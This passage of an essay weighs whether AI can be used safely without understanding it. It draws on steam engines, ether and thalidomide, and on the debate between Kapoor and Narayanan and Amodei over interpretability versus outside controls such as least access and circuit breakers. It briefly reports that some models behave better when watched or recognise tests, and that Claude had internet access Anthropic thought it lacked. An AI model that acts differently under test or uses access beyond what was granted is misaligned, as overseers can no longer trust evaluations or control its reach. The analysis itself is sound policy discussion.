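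Some of their evidence even supports the view that understanding limits what AI changes. They looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old techniques, largely because it is hard to foresee how a complex, less intelligible model will fail. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. Anyone who understood what the tool relied on could have spotted the problem before a hospital used it.

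The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Software offers some support for this view, since programmers evidently didn't need decades to adopt agents. At He and colleagues' company, AI's share of pull requests went from almost nothing to about 90% within a year of the order to double output. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. But software is unusually easy to try out and reverse, and even there, finished work has grown much less than code. Hospitals and courts will probably adopt AI more slowly.

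### Steam engines, ether and thalidomide

People have often used a technology long before they could explain it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. In 1846 the dentist William Morton showed surgeons in Boston that ether could keep a patient unconscious during an operation, and scientists still don't fully agree on how general anaesthetics work. Mine owners couldn't wait for a theory because their mines would have flooded, and AI companies face the same pressure to use systems before they can explain them.

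These examples are good evidence that people can use a technology without understanding how it works, but weaker evidence that doing so is safe. Engineers couldn't explain heat, but they knew what each part of the engine was for. Doctors knew much less about how ether worked, but they could watch the patient and adjust the dose. The London physician John Snow built inhalers that controlled the strength of the vapour, and he could predict fairly well what a given dose would do even though he had no theory of consciousness.

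Doctors using ether and engineers running boilers also had chances to correct mistakes. A bad dose harmed one patient, usually within minutes, and a bad boiler harmed the people near it, whereas a flaw in one AI model may reach millions of users at once. Ether was the same substance ten years later, so doctors' experience added up, but AI companies replace their models within months. Some AI models also behave better when they are being watched, which makes inspecting them less reliable than inspecting a boiler.

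Even with these advantages, learning by trial was deadly. Chloroform killed 15-year-old Hannah Greener within three months of its introduction as an anaesthetic, and boiler explosions on American steamboats killed thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

Trial and error works less well when harm takes time to appear. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors didn't connect it with severe birth defects until 1961. By then it had harmed thousands of babies. The drug relieved the symptoms patients took it for, so checking whether it worked didn't reveal the harm.

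An AI agent that handles invoices is fairly similar to ether, because its mistakes show up soon and the firm can usually correct them. An AI that trains its own successors is closer to thalidomide, because a flaw it passed on might not show until much later, when people depended on them. Amodei calls the lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". If he means only that nobody can explain the mechanism, anaesthetics are a precedent, though an anaesthetic can't make plans or recognise a test, and a doctor can stop giving it.

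### Whether safe use needs understanding at all

Kapoor told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. He warned of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand its internals. Society judges most technologies by whether they perform reliably in real conditions, and many effective safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, don't require examining its internals.

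He also distinguishes a model's capability from its power. However clever a model is, it can act only through the connections to the outside world that people give it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and Narayanan describe many ways to control that power, including auditing systems regularly, giving them only the access a job requires, making their actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop them when they cross a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor.

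Amodei had made the opposing argument two months before the interview. He expected powerful AI systems to be central to the economy and national security, and to act so autonomously that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

Kapoor and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor rejects only the need to understand a system's mechanism, since audits and monitoring are ways of understanding how it behaves. Amodei objects to *total* ignorance, so his position allows for partial knowledge. They still disagree about whether outside controls can be enough when a system has a lot of freedom to act.

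Kapoor's position is convincing for an agent with little access and reversible actions. It gets weaker as people give the agent more power, because the controls depend on developers knowing what a system can reach. In Anthropic's own incidents, Claude had internet access that the company believed it didn't have. Evidence of reliable performance is also harder to trust when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Auditing the model's internal workings would help, but nobody can yet do this well enough to rule out a hidden problem, so requiring such an audit now would in effect mean withholding autonomy. Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require these audits and asks them to make companies disclose their safety practices instead.

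### Limits that hold only if people enforce them

When Amodei calls ignorance unacceptable, he means that people should refuse to go ahead without understanding AI, not that AI would stop working if they did. One can tell the two kinds of limit apart by asking what would happen if everybody ignored them.

| Limit | What happens if everyone ignores it |
|---|---|
| A shortage of chips or electricity | The company still can't train the model |
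| An agent that usually fails at a task | The task still needs a person |
| A scientific prediction that nobody can interpret | Scientists still can't build a theory on it |
| A queue of code awaiting review | The firm releases the code without review |
| A law that lenders must explain decisions | Lenders use models that they can't explain |

Lack of understanding by itself stops progress mainly in work whose goal is understanding. Amodei writes that AI has become good at predicting patterns in DNA and proteins, but that these patterns are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight. Competitive pressure doesn't change that. Nearly everywhere else, including in Chen and Stratton's review queues, lack of understanding limits AI only because someone won't go ahead without checking.

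Competition puts firms with that unwillingness at a disadvantage. In the worked example, a firm that keeps review at 30% of the job works half as fast as a rival that cuts it to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that careless firms can also lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind. But they also say that a big reason for Cruise's failure was the loss of its licence, which was a regulator's decision rather than a result of competition. They leave military AI out of their analysis, though military rivals may be the least willing to spend time on checking.

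The case of thalidomide shows how much harm a single enforced limit can prevent. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve the drug, despite repeated pressure from the company, because she considered the evidence of its safety inadequate. She didn't know how it caused harm, or even that it caused birth defects, but the law let her make the company wait, and the United States escaped most of the damage. By contrast, Anthropic's threshold for counting AI progress as dramatically accelerated is part of a safety policy that the company wrote and can revise.
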